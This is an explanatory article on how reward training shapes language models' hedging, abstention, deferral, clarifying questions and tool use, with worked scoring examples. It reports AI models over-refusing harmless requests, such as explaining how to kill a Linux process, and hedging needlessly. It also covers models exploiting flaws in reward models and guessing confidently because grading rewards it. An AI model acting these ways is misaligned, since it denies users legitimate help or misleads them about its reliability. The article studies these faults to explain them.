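# Why reward-trained language models hedge, defer, ask clarifying questions and use tools

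## The behaviours and the training that shapes them

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn such a model into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude by training it further. Much of this training uses rewards. The model writes a response, a person or a program scores it, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Assistants trained this way sometimes qualify their answers, say that they do not know, send the user to a doctor or a lawyer, ask what the user meant, or look something up before answering. Developers wanted some of this behaviour, and some of it is a by-product of the rewards they chose.

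### One request, seven responses

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues use the question "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" to illustrate five response strategies. A user who types only this has made an underspecified request, meaning one that leaves out information a good answer depends on. The model has not seen the outfit and has no information about the event, but it still has to produce a response.

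| Response | What the model might produce |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | "Yes, it is!" |
| Hedge | "Probably, if the event is casual. For a formal dinner you may want a jacket." |
| Abstention | "I can't tell, because I haven't seen the outfit." |
| Deferral | "Your host knows the dress code, so I would leave it to them." |
| Refusal | "I don't comment on how people look." |
| Clarifying question | "What are you wearing and what is the dress code?" |
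| Tool call | A search of the user's e-mail for the invitation |

A model gives a plain answer when it commits to one claim. It hedges when it gives a weaker answer, either by expressing doubt or by listing several possibilities and letting the user pick. It abstains when it gives no answer, either because it does not know or because the question has no answer. It defers when it leaves the answer or the decision to someone else, such as a doctor, a lawyer or the user. It refuses when it declines a request as harmful or not allowed, regardless of what it knows. It asks a clarifying question when it checks what the user meant before doing the task.

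A tool call is a step in which the model uses an outside program, such as a search engine or a calculator. As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model writes a structured request naming the tool and its inputs, separate software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. So a tool call usually postpones the choice among the other responses. If the tool finds the invitation and it specifies black tie, the model still has to answer, hedge or ask about the outfit.

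Real replies mix these types, and researchers draw the lines between them in different places. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) use "abstention" for a range of replies that includes refusals on grounds of harm and cautious answers with a disclaimer. They call a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." a partial abstention. Under the narrower definitions above it is a hedge, because the user does get an answer. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) use "refusal" broadly instead, and divide it into cases where the model cannot comply and cases where it should not. Their "cannot" cases include missing context and information that nobody has, which are abstentions in the narrow sense. These differences matter when comparing studies, because a measured rise in "refusals" may mean that a model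 is admitting ignorance more often.

### Doubt about facts, doubt about meaning, and judgments of harm

Three different things can keep a model from answering plainly. It may lack the facts, it may have them but be given an ambiguous request, or its training may lead it to treat the request as harmful.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate the two kinds of doubt with a formula. Write *q* for the question as typed, *d* for one possible meaning of it, and *a* for an answer. Then

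P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*a* | *d*) · P(*d* | *q*), summed over the possible meanings *d*.

P(*d* | *q*) represents uncertainty about what the question means (denotational uncertainty), and P(*a* | *d*) represents uncertainty about the facts (epistemic uncertainty). One of the paper's examples is the question of where "the new Fallout game" takes place. Someone may know the setting of every game in the series but not know which game the user means.

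Doubt about what the user means and doubt about the facts can produce the same probability that an answer is correct. Suppose a user asks whether an outfit suits an event that is equally likely to be a wedding or a barbecue, and the outfit would certainly suit the barbecue and certainly not the wedding. The probability that "yes" is correct is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. If the event is certainly a wedding, but in a country whose customs the model doesn't know, the probability may again be ½. One question to the user resolves the first case. In the second, the user may have nothing to add, and a search would help more. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) reserves clarifying questions for cases where the user's intent is unclear but the model could answer once the user explained, and a single confidence score cannot identify those cases.

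Judgments of harm are separate from both kinds of doubt. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines safety refusal as declining a harmful or disallowed request even when the model is capable of complying, and abstention as declining because the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Both can apply to the same request. For example, a user who asks a text-only model for a graphic image wants something that the model cannot make and, under many content policies, should not make. The outfit question is harmless, so refusing it on safety grounds would be a mistake.

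### How the training works, stage by stage

**Pretraining.** The model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may go on to ask for the capital of Germany. People who write on the web hedge, admit ignorance, recommend doctors and ask each other what they mean, so a base model can already produce the wording of most of the seven responses. But it lacks a settled habit of choosing one of them in reply to a user. Researchers have largely not explored how much pretraining affects that later choice, and Wen and colleagues found no existing research on abstention at this stage.

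Developers next use **supervised fine-tuning**, which trains the model to imitate example responses. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used examples covering some 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The model can learn all seven behaviours at this stage by copying. If the examples contain "I don't know", the model learns to write it, and some developers deliberately replace a model's wrong answers with those words. The model learns refusals the same way, from safety examples that typically open with a refusal and then give a reason (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026). Tool calls depend on this stage more than the other behaviours do, because the model must learn an exact format. Developers usually leave the tool's output out of the training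 loss so that the model learns to write the call rather than to predict the result.

Imitation can also remove a behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to abstain as well as build it. Missing examples also affect what a model learns. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the user wanted and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it removes many of the requests where a clarifying question would be the natural reply.

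Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with judgments about which responses are better. For InstructGPT, a contractor ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs of a better and a worse response. Many developers now have another language model do some of the comparing, which is cheaper but may pass on that model's biases. Raters' instructions and tastes both influence which behaviours are rewarded. For example, a rater comparing a long hedge with a short clarifying question must prefer one, and relies on personal taste where the written guidelines don't settle the choice.

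**Fitting the reward model.** Developers then train a reward model to predict these preferences. It assigns each response a single number *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The predicted chance that a rater will prefer one response to another is 50% when their scores are equal, about 73% when the first leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. Each score covers the whole response, with no separate component for truth or for calibration, the match between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right. A caveat therefore earns reward only to the extent that caveats were associated with preferred responses in the training data, and the reward model may also reward caveats on questions where no rater would have wanted one.

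**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.** The fine-tuned model now writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find oddities in the reward model that earn points without pleasing anybody. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a charge for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The charge is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In words: a response costs the model more, the more likely training has made it compared with the starting point. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, the quantity to maximise is

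*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · log [ π(*y* | *x*) / π_start(*y* | *x*) ],

where π and π_start are the probabilities that the current and the starting model give to that response, and β sets the strength of the charge.

Lambert shows that under the policy that maximises the average of this quantity, each response has a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(*r*/β). Suppose the fine-tuned model meets the outfit request with one clarifying question for every 99 answers, and all the answers earn the same reward. For questions to become as common as answers, a question must earn about 4.6β more than an answer, because the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. A behaviour that supervised fine-tuning has already made common can stay common without this extra reward. Rare behaviours are also harder to reinforce, because the algorithm can only reinforce responses that the model writes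 during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, in which less exploitation of the reward's flaws also means less exploration.

Some developers omit the KL penalty, as in the default set-up of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Others skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which β has a similar role.

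In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts a learned judge with a program such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check on the answer to a maths problem. No rater's preferences affect the score, so politeness and caution earn no reward unless someone writes them into the check. The score for "I don't know" depends on the scoring rule. If a right answer gets one point and everything else gets zero, abstaining scores the same as making an error. Training can encourage tool calls, however. When a task takes several steps, the reward usually arrives at the end, and the model learns from whether its searches and calculations helped to solve the problem. A clarifying question can earn reward only if the training set-up includes a person or program to reply to it.

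Developers seldom run these stages just once and in this order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by running RLVR, fine-tuning on filtered outputs of the resulting model, and then running a last round that mixed program-checked rewards with preference rewards. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into a single model. A finished assistant's tendency to hedge may therefore have begun at one stage, strengthened at another and reached the final model through training to imitate earlier models.

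### Judging intent

Three questions help to separate what developers intended from what they merely got.

Instructions to raters and published documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, can show whether a developer asked for a behaviour in writing. Lambert counts such documents among the few tools for comparing a model's actual behaviour with its designers' intentions, but adds that outsiders do not know how much effort a company puts into making the model follow them. A written request is therefore evidence that the developer wanted the behaviour, but does not establish that the training promoted it.

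When a program checks the answers, one can read its rule to see whether the reward favoured a behaviour. When a reward model scores them, one can compare its scores for the same answer with and without a caveat, or change the reward and train again. These checks matter because some behaviour owes little to rewards. Lambert recalls chat models of 2023 that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and he attributes this partly to deployment settings such as the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation.

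A side effect is a behaviour that the reward produces but the developer did not want, or did not want in that place or amount. The same deferral can therefore be intended in one conversation and a side effect in another, as when a model tells a user to see a doctor about chest pain and then gives the same advice about a paper cut.

Critics blame the same kind of training for opposite faults. Lambert lists hedging, self-doubt, excessive apology and needless refusals among the signs that developers of early chat models had over-optimised a reward. Ouyang and colleagues likewise mention InstructGPT's long, hedging answers to simple questions. But Lambert's examples of over-optimisation also include wordy, confident-sounding responses that score well without helping anyone, and he warns that preference data can reward sounding confident over being accurate or suitably unsure. Both complaints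 may be true, since a model can hedge on questions it answers reliably and still sound certain on questions it doesn't. A simple preference among raters for either caution or confidence would therefore not explain both faults.

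## The theory of answering, hedging and abstaining

To express doubt on the right questions, a model needs training that depends on what that model knows. In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that supervised fine-tuning lacks this property and that training with rewards can have it. Whether a given reward provides it depends largely on the points assigned to right, wrong, hedged and missing answers, because these determine which response has the highest expected score at each level of certainty.

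### Why imitation teaches the wording of doubt but not its place

According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured a pretrained model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as training in how to use it. In one of his examples, the model is trained to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked the genre of *Star Wars*. The model already has this fact, so imitating the answer teaches it to state what it has stored. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the answer, "Solo", was not in the pretraining text, imitating it teaches the model to produce a plausible title when it has not stored the fact. Training on a correct answer can therefore teach the model to hallucinate, that is, to state plausible falsehoods as fact.

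The people who write the examples can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has stored. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model imitates a larger model's answers. Goldberg (2023) restated the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and added that the small model may also make the reverse error, copying "I don't know" on questions it could have answered.

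A reward avoids the problem because it scores answers that the model itself wrote. Invented answers mostly score badly because they are wrong, while answers drawn from stored facts mostly score well, so developers don't have to find out in advance what the model knows. They still need to supply examples of doubt for the reward to reinforce. In Schulman's recipe, the model first imitates expressions of doubt, admissions of error and challenges to false premises, then learns through reinforcement learning when each is appropriate. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. It doesn't apply to summaries, which can rely on the supplied text, or to stories, which don't have to be true.

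Some readers of Goldberg's post doubted that fine-tuning leaves a model's stored facts unchanged. If training adjusts all of the model's parameters, training on the Han Solo example may add the fact to the model. The evidence partly supports both views. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on new facts at first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it.

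Another reader pointed to InstructGPT, whose supervised version hallucinated less than the versions then trained with RLHF. Someone pointed out in reply that this was true only of the largest model. Even so, the result weakens the use of Schulman's argument to defend RLHF as practised. It weakens the argument itself less, because the argument requires a reward that tracks the truth. Schulman acknowledged that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that raters often lack the information to check a claim.

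The claim that *only* a reward can teach a model when to doubt also needs a qualification, because a model can learn this by imitation when developers replace its wrong answers with "I don't know" in the fine-tuning examples, fitting them to its own knowledge. This is not a counterexample under Goldberg's broad definition of reinforcement learning, which includes any method with an external scoring function. Under either definition, somebody or something still has to score the model's own answers at some stage.

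### The answer threshold

Goldberg suggested a reward that gives a lot for a right answer, something middling for abstaining and a heavy loss for a wrong answer, and warned that it is hard to get right. The simplest version gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

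*p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · (−λ) = *p* − λ(1 − *p*).

Answering beats abstaining when its expected reward is above zero, which means when *p* > λ/(1 + λ). Suppose the model's best answer to a question is right with probability 0.6.

| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold | Expected score for answering at *p* = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
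| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows, and only the penalty differs. The model doesn't need to calculate the expected score to learn when to abstain. If it gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time and λ is 3, answering loses 0.6 points on average and abstaining loses nothing, so training makes abstaining on those questions more likely.

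Statisticians call this result Chow's rule, which the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in terms of losses, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one, and *c* for declining to answer. The best policy is to decline whenever the most probable answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. Setting *c* = 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold above.

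*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With *c* = 0.2, the model should answer whenever the probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A model with only a rough estimate of its own reliability can therefore abstain well, provided the estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold.

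A single threshold relies on confidence being equally well calibrated on every subject, as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* notes. Suppose λ is 3 and a model's internal confidence is 0.8 on questions about both history and drug doses, but it is right 90% of the time on history and 60% on doses. It will answer both kinds, gaining an average of 0.6 points per history question and losing an average of 0.6 per dose question. To address this, the survey describes setting separate thresholds for different regions of the input space or recalibrating the confidence before applying a threshold.

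### Adding a hedge, and then a reward for tone

Real assistants can also hedge. A scoring rule can account for this by giving a hedged answer a smaller reward than a plain one when it is right and a smaller penalty when it is wrong. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 if right and loses 3 if wrong, a hedged answer earns 0.6 or loses 1, and abstaining earns 0. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected scores are 4*p* − 3 for the plain answer and 1.6*p* − 1 for the hedge. Abstaining is then best when *p* is below 0.625, hedging is best between 0.625 and about 0.833, and a plain answer is best above that.

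Each response has its own range of accuracy, so a reader could infer from a hedge that the model is right between 62.5% and 83.3% of the time.

University teachers have used the same idea on students. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes a computer-based test at University College London in which students rated their confidence in each answer at one of three levels. A right answer earned 1, 2 or 3 marks, depending on the level, and a wrong one scored 0, −2 or −6. The lowest level gives the highest expected mark when the probability of being right is below 67%, the middle level when it is between 67% and 80%, and the top level when it is above 80%. Over 107 practice sessions, students were right on 56%, 71% and 83% of their answers at the three levels, each within the range where that level is the best choice. The students were volunteers and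 had been told the cut-offs. Language models in training are usually not told such cut-offs.

Adding a flat bonus of 0.5 points for hedged wording, whether the answer is right or wrong, raises the hedge's expected score to 1.6*p* − 0.5.

| *p* | Silence | Plain answer | Hedge | Hedge with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −1.8 | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
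| 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

With the bonus, hedging is the best response at every *p* above 0.3125. Even at certainty, it scores 1.1 points, compared with 1 for a plain answer. The model would hedge on the capital of France, and it would also hedge on guesses where it should have abstained, because the bonus offsets part of the penalty for being wrong. Users could no longer infer the model's confidence from its wording, which would be the same at *p* = 0.35 and at *p* = 1. Any bonus above 0.4 is enough to eliminate plain answers.

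Giving the same half point to plain wording instead can produce the opposite fault. The plain answer's expected score becomes 4*p* − 2.5, which equals the scores for hedging and silence at *p* = 0.625 and exceeds both at higher values of *p*. Hedging is then never the best choice, and the model states an answer flatly even when its chance of being right is little more than 62.5%. A reward for tone can therefore cause either of the faults people complain about in chat models, and a reward model that scores caution higher on some topics and confidence higher on others could cause both in one assistant.

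### Right-or-wrong grading

Much grading gives no points for hedging or abstaining. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech made this central to their explanation of why hallucinations persist.

Their account begins with pretraining, where they ask why a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. They turn a base model into a classifier of statements: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and as an error otherwise. They then imagine testing this classifier on a mixture, half of it true statements and half plausible errors picked at random. In the simplest case, without prompts, they prove that

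error rate in generation ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is small as well, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so the classifier can do little better than chance on those that the training text didn't mention. For such arbitrary facts the authors derive a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid all these errors, but it would fit the training text very badly.

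Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading works against this. A grader is binary if it gives every response 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. Under a binary grader, which is the case λ = 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Some answer must have a chance above zero of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while an abstention scores exactly zero. For example, a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

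To see how common such grading is, the authors examined ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that feature in influential leaderboards.

| Benchmark | How it scores a response | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | A language model judges whether the answer matches the reference | None |
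| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice, or a match judged by a language model | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the response followed the instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | A software patch must pass unit tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model grades on a 10-point scale | Partial |

WildBench, the one exception, may still favour guessing. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 points to a fair response that contains hallucinations but 3 or 4 to one that does not meaningfully help the user, and a grader might well put "I don't know" in the lower category. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, would have a calibration error of zero.

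OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article, shows how much such scoring can hide. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses λ points, the scores per hundred questions become 24 − 75λ and 22 − 26λ, and the newer model leads for any λ above about 0.04. At λ = 1 the scores are −51 and −4, both lower than the 0 a model would get by abstaining on every question.

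The proposed remedy is to state the threshold in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This reverses the answer-threshold calculation by computing the penalty from the desired *t*: 1 point for *t* = 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The preprint lists 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) Several exams for humans have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

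Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions should state the threshold, because a model that isn't told it has to compromise between possible penalties. A model tuned for a penalty of 1 will do badly under a penalty of 9, and developers would never agree on which penalty is correct. If the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by abstaining exactly when its chance of being right is below the stated figure. They call this behavioural calibration, and an auditor can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different values of *t*. They also want the main benchmarks to state a threshold, because they think a separate hallucination test, however good, would have little influence against hundreds of tests that favour guessing.

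The claim that benchmarks shape behaviour is the least certain part of this account. Developers don't normally use benchmark scores as training rewards, and OpenAI's article acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Benchmarks influence behaviour indirectly, because developers keep the methods and model versions that score well. The link is more direct in RLVR, where the reward itself often depends on whether the answer is right or wrong. But the 2025 paper reports no experiment in which changing the scoring changed a model's behaviour, and testing that requires training runs with error penalties.

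### Objections to the incentive account

Some critics hold that hallucination is inevitable whatever the incentives. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) offers several proofs. One numbers all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the "truth" for each input as something other than what the model with the same number outputs for it, so every model is wrong on at least one input. Another uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this for every program, so a model that must reply yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs.

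OpenAI replies that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The reply succeeds against the halting proof, which allows only the outputs yes and no, but the list argument counts any output that differs from the defined truth as a hallucination, including an honest "I don't know". The proofs establish that no model can answer everything correctly, and OpenAI agrees in its article that accuracy will never reach 100%. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says that later training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. That is compatible with the theorems, although a model at that point might be able to answer very little, like the trivial system. Mohsin and colleagues also list binary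 grading among the causes of hallucination, so the two sides partly agree on the causes.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the account more thoroughly. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, must always produce a next token, and that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a claim is true. A learned "I don't know" is, in their view, just another pattern triggered by context. They argue that incentives can change the style of the output and may reduce the number of guesses, but can't give the model a way to detect when its claims lack a factual basis. As evidence, they cite their own experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces an abstention when the check fails. They report that it prevented every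 false answer.

The point about withholding output is weak, because "I don't know" is a string of tokens that training can make more or less likely, like any other. The point about knowledge is more serious, but it is an empirical matter. Chow's rule requires only a signal that is higher on questions the model gets right than on those it gets wrong, not beliefs in any philosophical sense. A statistical trace of how often a fact appeared in the training text might serve. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' internal activations predict whether their answers are accurate. OpenAI's article adds that judging one's limits can be easier than answering. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori. The Licensing Oracle shows that an external check works where a database covers the subject, but not how well an internal signal works elsewhere.

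Another weakness, which Kalai and colleagues largely concede, is that their three categories (right, wrong, "I don't know") leave out degrees of error, hedges and clarifying questions. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is a mistake that their framework can't represent. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since binary grading still favours a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

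The account also does little to explain excessive caution. Under right-or-wrong grading, a hedge never scores higher than a plain answer, so training only on such grading gives a model no incentive to qualify answers it gets right. When assistants hedge on easy questions, something else must be the cause, and human preferences are an obvious candidate.

### What a comparison leaves out

Schulman also saw a problem with RLHF, where the reward comes from comparisons. A ranking records which of two answers is better but not by how much, and he thought a model needs the size of the difference to learn when to express doubt.

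In the hedge example with the original payoffs, hedging lowers the score by 0.4 points when the answer is right (from 1 to 0.6) and raises it by 2 points when the answer is wrong (from −3 to −1). The plain answer is therefore better only if 0.4*p* > 2(1 − *p*), which again gives the threshold of 0.833. Raters who share these values, can check the facts, and see both wordings of the same answer will pick the plain one when the answer is right and the hedged one when it is wrong. Each choice enters the data as one win, with no record that the second kind matters five times as much as the first, so the choices are compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1.

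Reward models fill the gap by assuming that the more often raters choose one answer over another, the larger the difference in value between the two. This assumption is part of the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that links reward scores to raters' choices. If the raters in the example are 95% consistent in both situations, the fitted difference is about 2.9 points in each, and the threshold for a plain answer falls to 0.5. A model trained on that reward would answer plainly at *p* = 0.6, where abstaining is the best option by the raters' own values and a plain answer is the worst.

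Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object to this assumption in general terms. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are almost equal, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, too few to estimate a frequency for that pair. A reward model can pool similar pairs, but that recovers only how consistent raters are, not how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses comparisons alone can always select the model the developer would prefer, because two developers with different priorities across prompts can produce identical comparison data.

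Another problem is that raters who cannot check the facts rely heavily on wording. If they choose the hedged version of an answer 62% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong, the Bradley–Terry formula gives hedged wording a bonus of about half a point in both cases. The effect of this bonus depends on how many points the same reward model gives for being right.

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, which took raters roughly 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. On held-out data, a model trained on the payments predicted their size with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. The payments were hypothetical, and the tests covered preferences in general without measuring hedging separately. In principle, such data could show that raters value a caveat on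 a wrong answer five times as much as they dislike one on a right answer. But a rater who mistakes a false answer for a true one will misjudge the value of its caveat.

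## The theory of asking, looking up and deferring

The scoring rules above treat the model's knowledge as fixed, but the model can add to it by asking a clarifying question, searching, or pausing for the user's approval. Each of these steps has an immediate downside, such as taking up the user's time, but raises the chance of a good result later. Training encourages such a step only if the reward reflects the later benefit as well as the immediate downside.

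### What a question is worth

Suppose a user describes an outfit and asks whether it suits "the event". The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a wedding and 0.4 to a barbecue, and knows the right advice for each. Advice for the actual event is worth 1 point to the user, and advice for the other event is worth nothing. Advice for a wedding only is therefore worth 0.6 points on average. A hedge that covers both events always contains the right advice, but the user has to read and sort it, which subtracts 0.2 points and leaves 0.8. Asking which event it is subtracts 0.1 points for the inconvenience to the user but leads to the right advice, so it is worth 0.9.

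| Response | Value over the whole conversation | Score from raters who see only the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer about weddings | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Advice for both events | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clarifying question | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Asking the clarifying question is the best response over the whole conversation. But raters who see only the first turn see a reply without advice, and if they score it 0.3, the hedge scores higher. Making the request less clear would not change this, because the hedge scores 0.8 whatever the probabilities are, so a model trained on these scores would learn never to ask.

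Decision theorists call the expected improvement from an answer the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Write *b* for the model's present belief about what the user wants, *V*(*b*) for the expected value of the best response under that belief, and *b_y* for the belief after the user gives answer *y*. The value of a question is then

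VoI = Σ P(*y*) · *V*(*b_y*) − *V*(*b*), summed over the possible answers *y*,

and the model should ask when this exceeds the cost of asking. In the example, the best immediate response is the hedge, worth 0.8, and the value after an answer is 1. The question is therefore worth 0.2 and costs 0.1. If it cost the user more than 0.2, the hedge would be better. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) approaches the same choice through expected regret, the amount one expects to lose by acting now instead of with full knowledge. The hedge has an expected regret of 0.2, which is also the most that any question could be worth here.

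The formula includes the stakes, which a fixed confidence cut-off ignores. Suppose a model is 95% sure of the user's meaning and can only act or ask. If success earns 1 point, a question that settles the matter is worth 0.05 points, less than the 0.1-point penalty for asking. If success earns 10 points, the question is worth 0.5 points and the model should ask. Dong and colleagues built this contrast into a test in which naming the right animal out of 100 earned 1 point and choosing the right diagnosis out of 15 earned 10. Across this test and others on flights and shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They did the calculation while the models (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were responding and did not train them, so the result supports the rule as a guide to good behaviour but does not show that models learn it from any reward.

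A question can be pointless even when the model is very unsure. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) explains that a question has no positive value if the answer doesn't change the system's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its next actions. For example, if an outfit suits every wedding, asking which wedding it is for only wastes the user's time.

Even a relevant question can be unnecessary if the user can easily correct a wrong answer. Suppose the model answers for a wedding, and a user who meant a barbecue can reply "No, it's a barbecue", which reduces the value of the exchange by 0.2. Answering at once then has an expected value of 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.92, slightly more than asking. If the mistake reduces the value by more than 0.25, perhaps because the user has already bought a suit, asking is better again.

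*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) included such corrections in its calculations and found that asking often had no advantage over acting and accepting a correction. On a household planning task, its method satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents adapted poorly and asked less as their reasoning effort rose. A language model simulated the user in these tests, and real people may be less patient or less clear. Still, the calculation shows that asking few questions is a fault when mistakes are hard to undo, but not in itself.

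### When looking something up pays

A tool call follows the same logic, with the cost falling mainly on computing and waiting time. Take the earlier scoring rule, with 1 point for a right answer and −λ for a wrong one, and suppose that a search costs *k* points and always finds the right answer. If the model's own answer has probability *p* of being right, answering from memory earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*), while searching earns 1 − *k*. Searching is better when

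(1 − *p*)(1 + λ) > *k*.

The left side is the chance of a mistake times the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. Let *p* be 0.9 and *k* be 0.2.

| Error penalty λ | Gain from searching, before its cost | Score from memory | Score with search | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Answer from memory |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Search |

A higher error penalty therefore raises tool use, even though the model's knowledge is the same in both rows. Without a tool, a model facing λ = 3 should abstain whenever *p* is below 0.75. With this tool, it should never abstain, because searching earns 0.8 and abstaining earns 0. It should search whenever *p* is below 0.95 and otherwise answer from memory.

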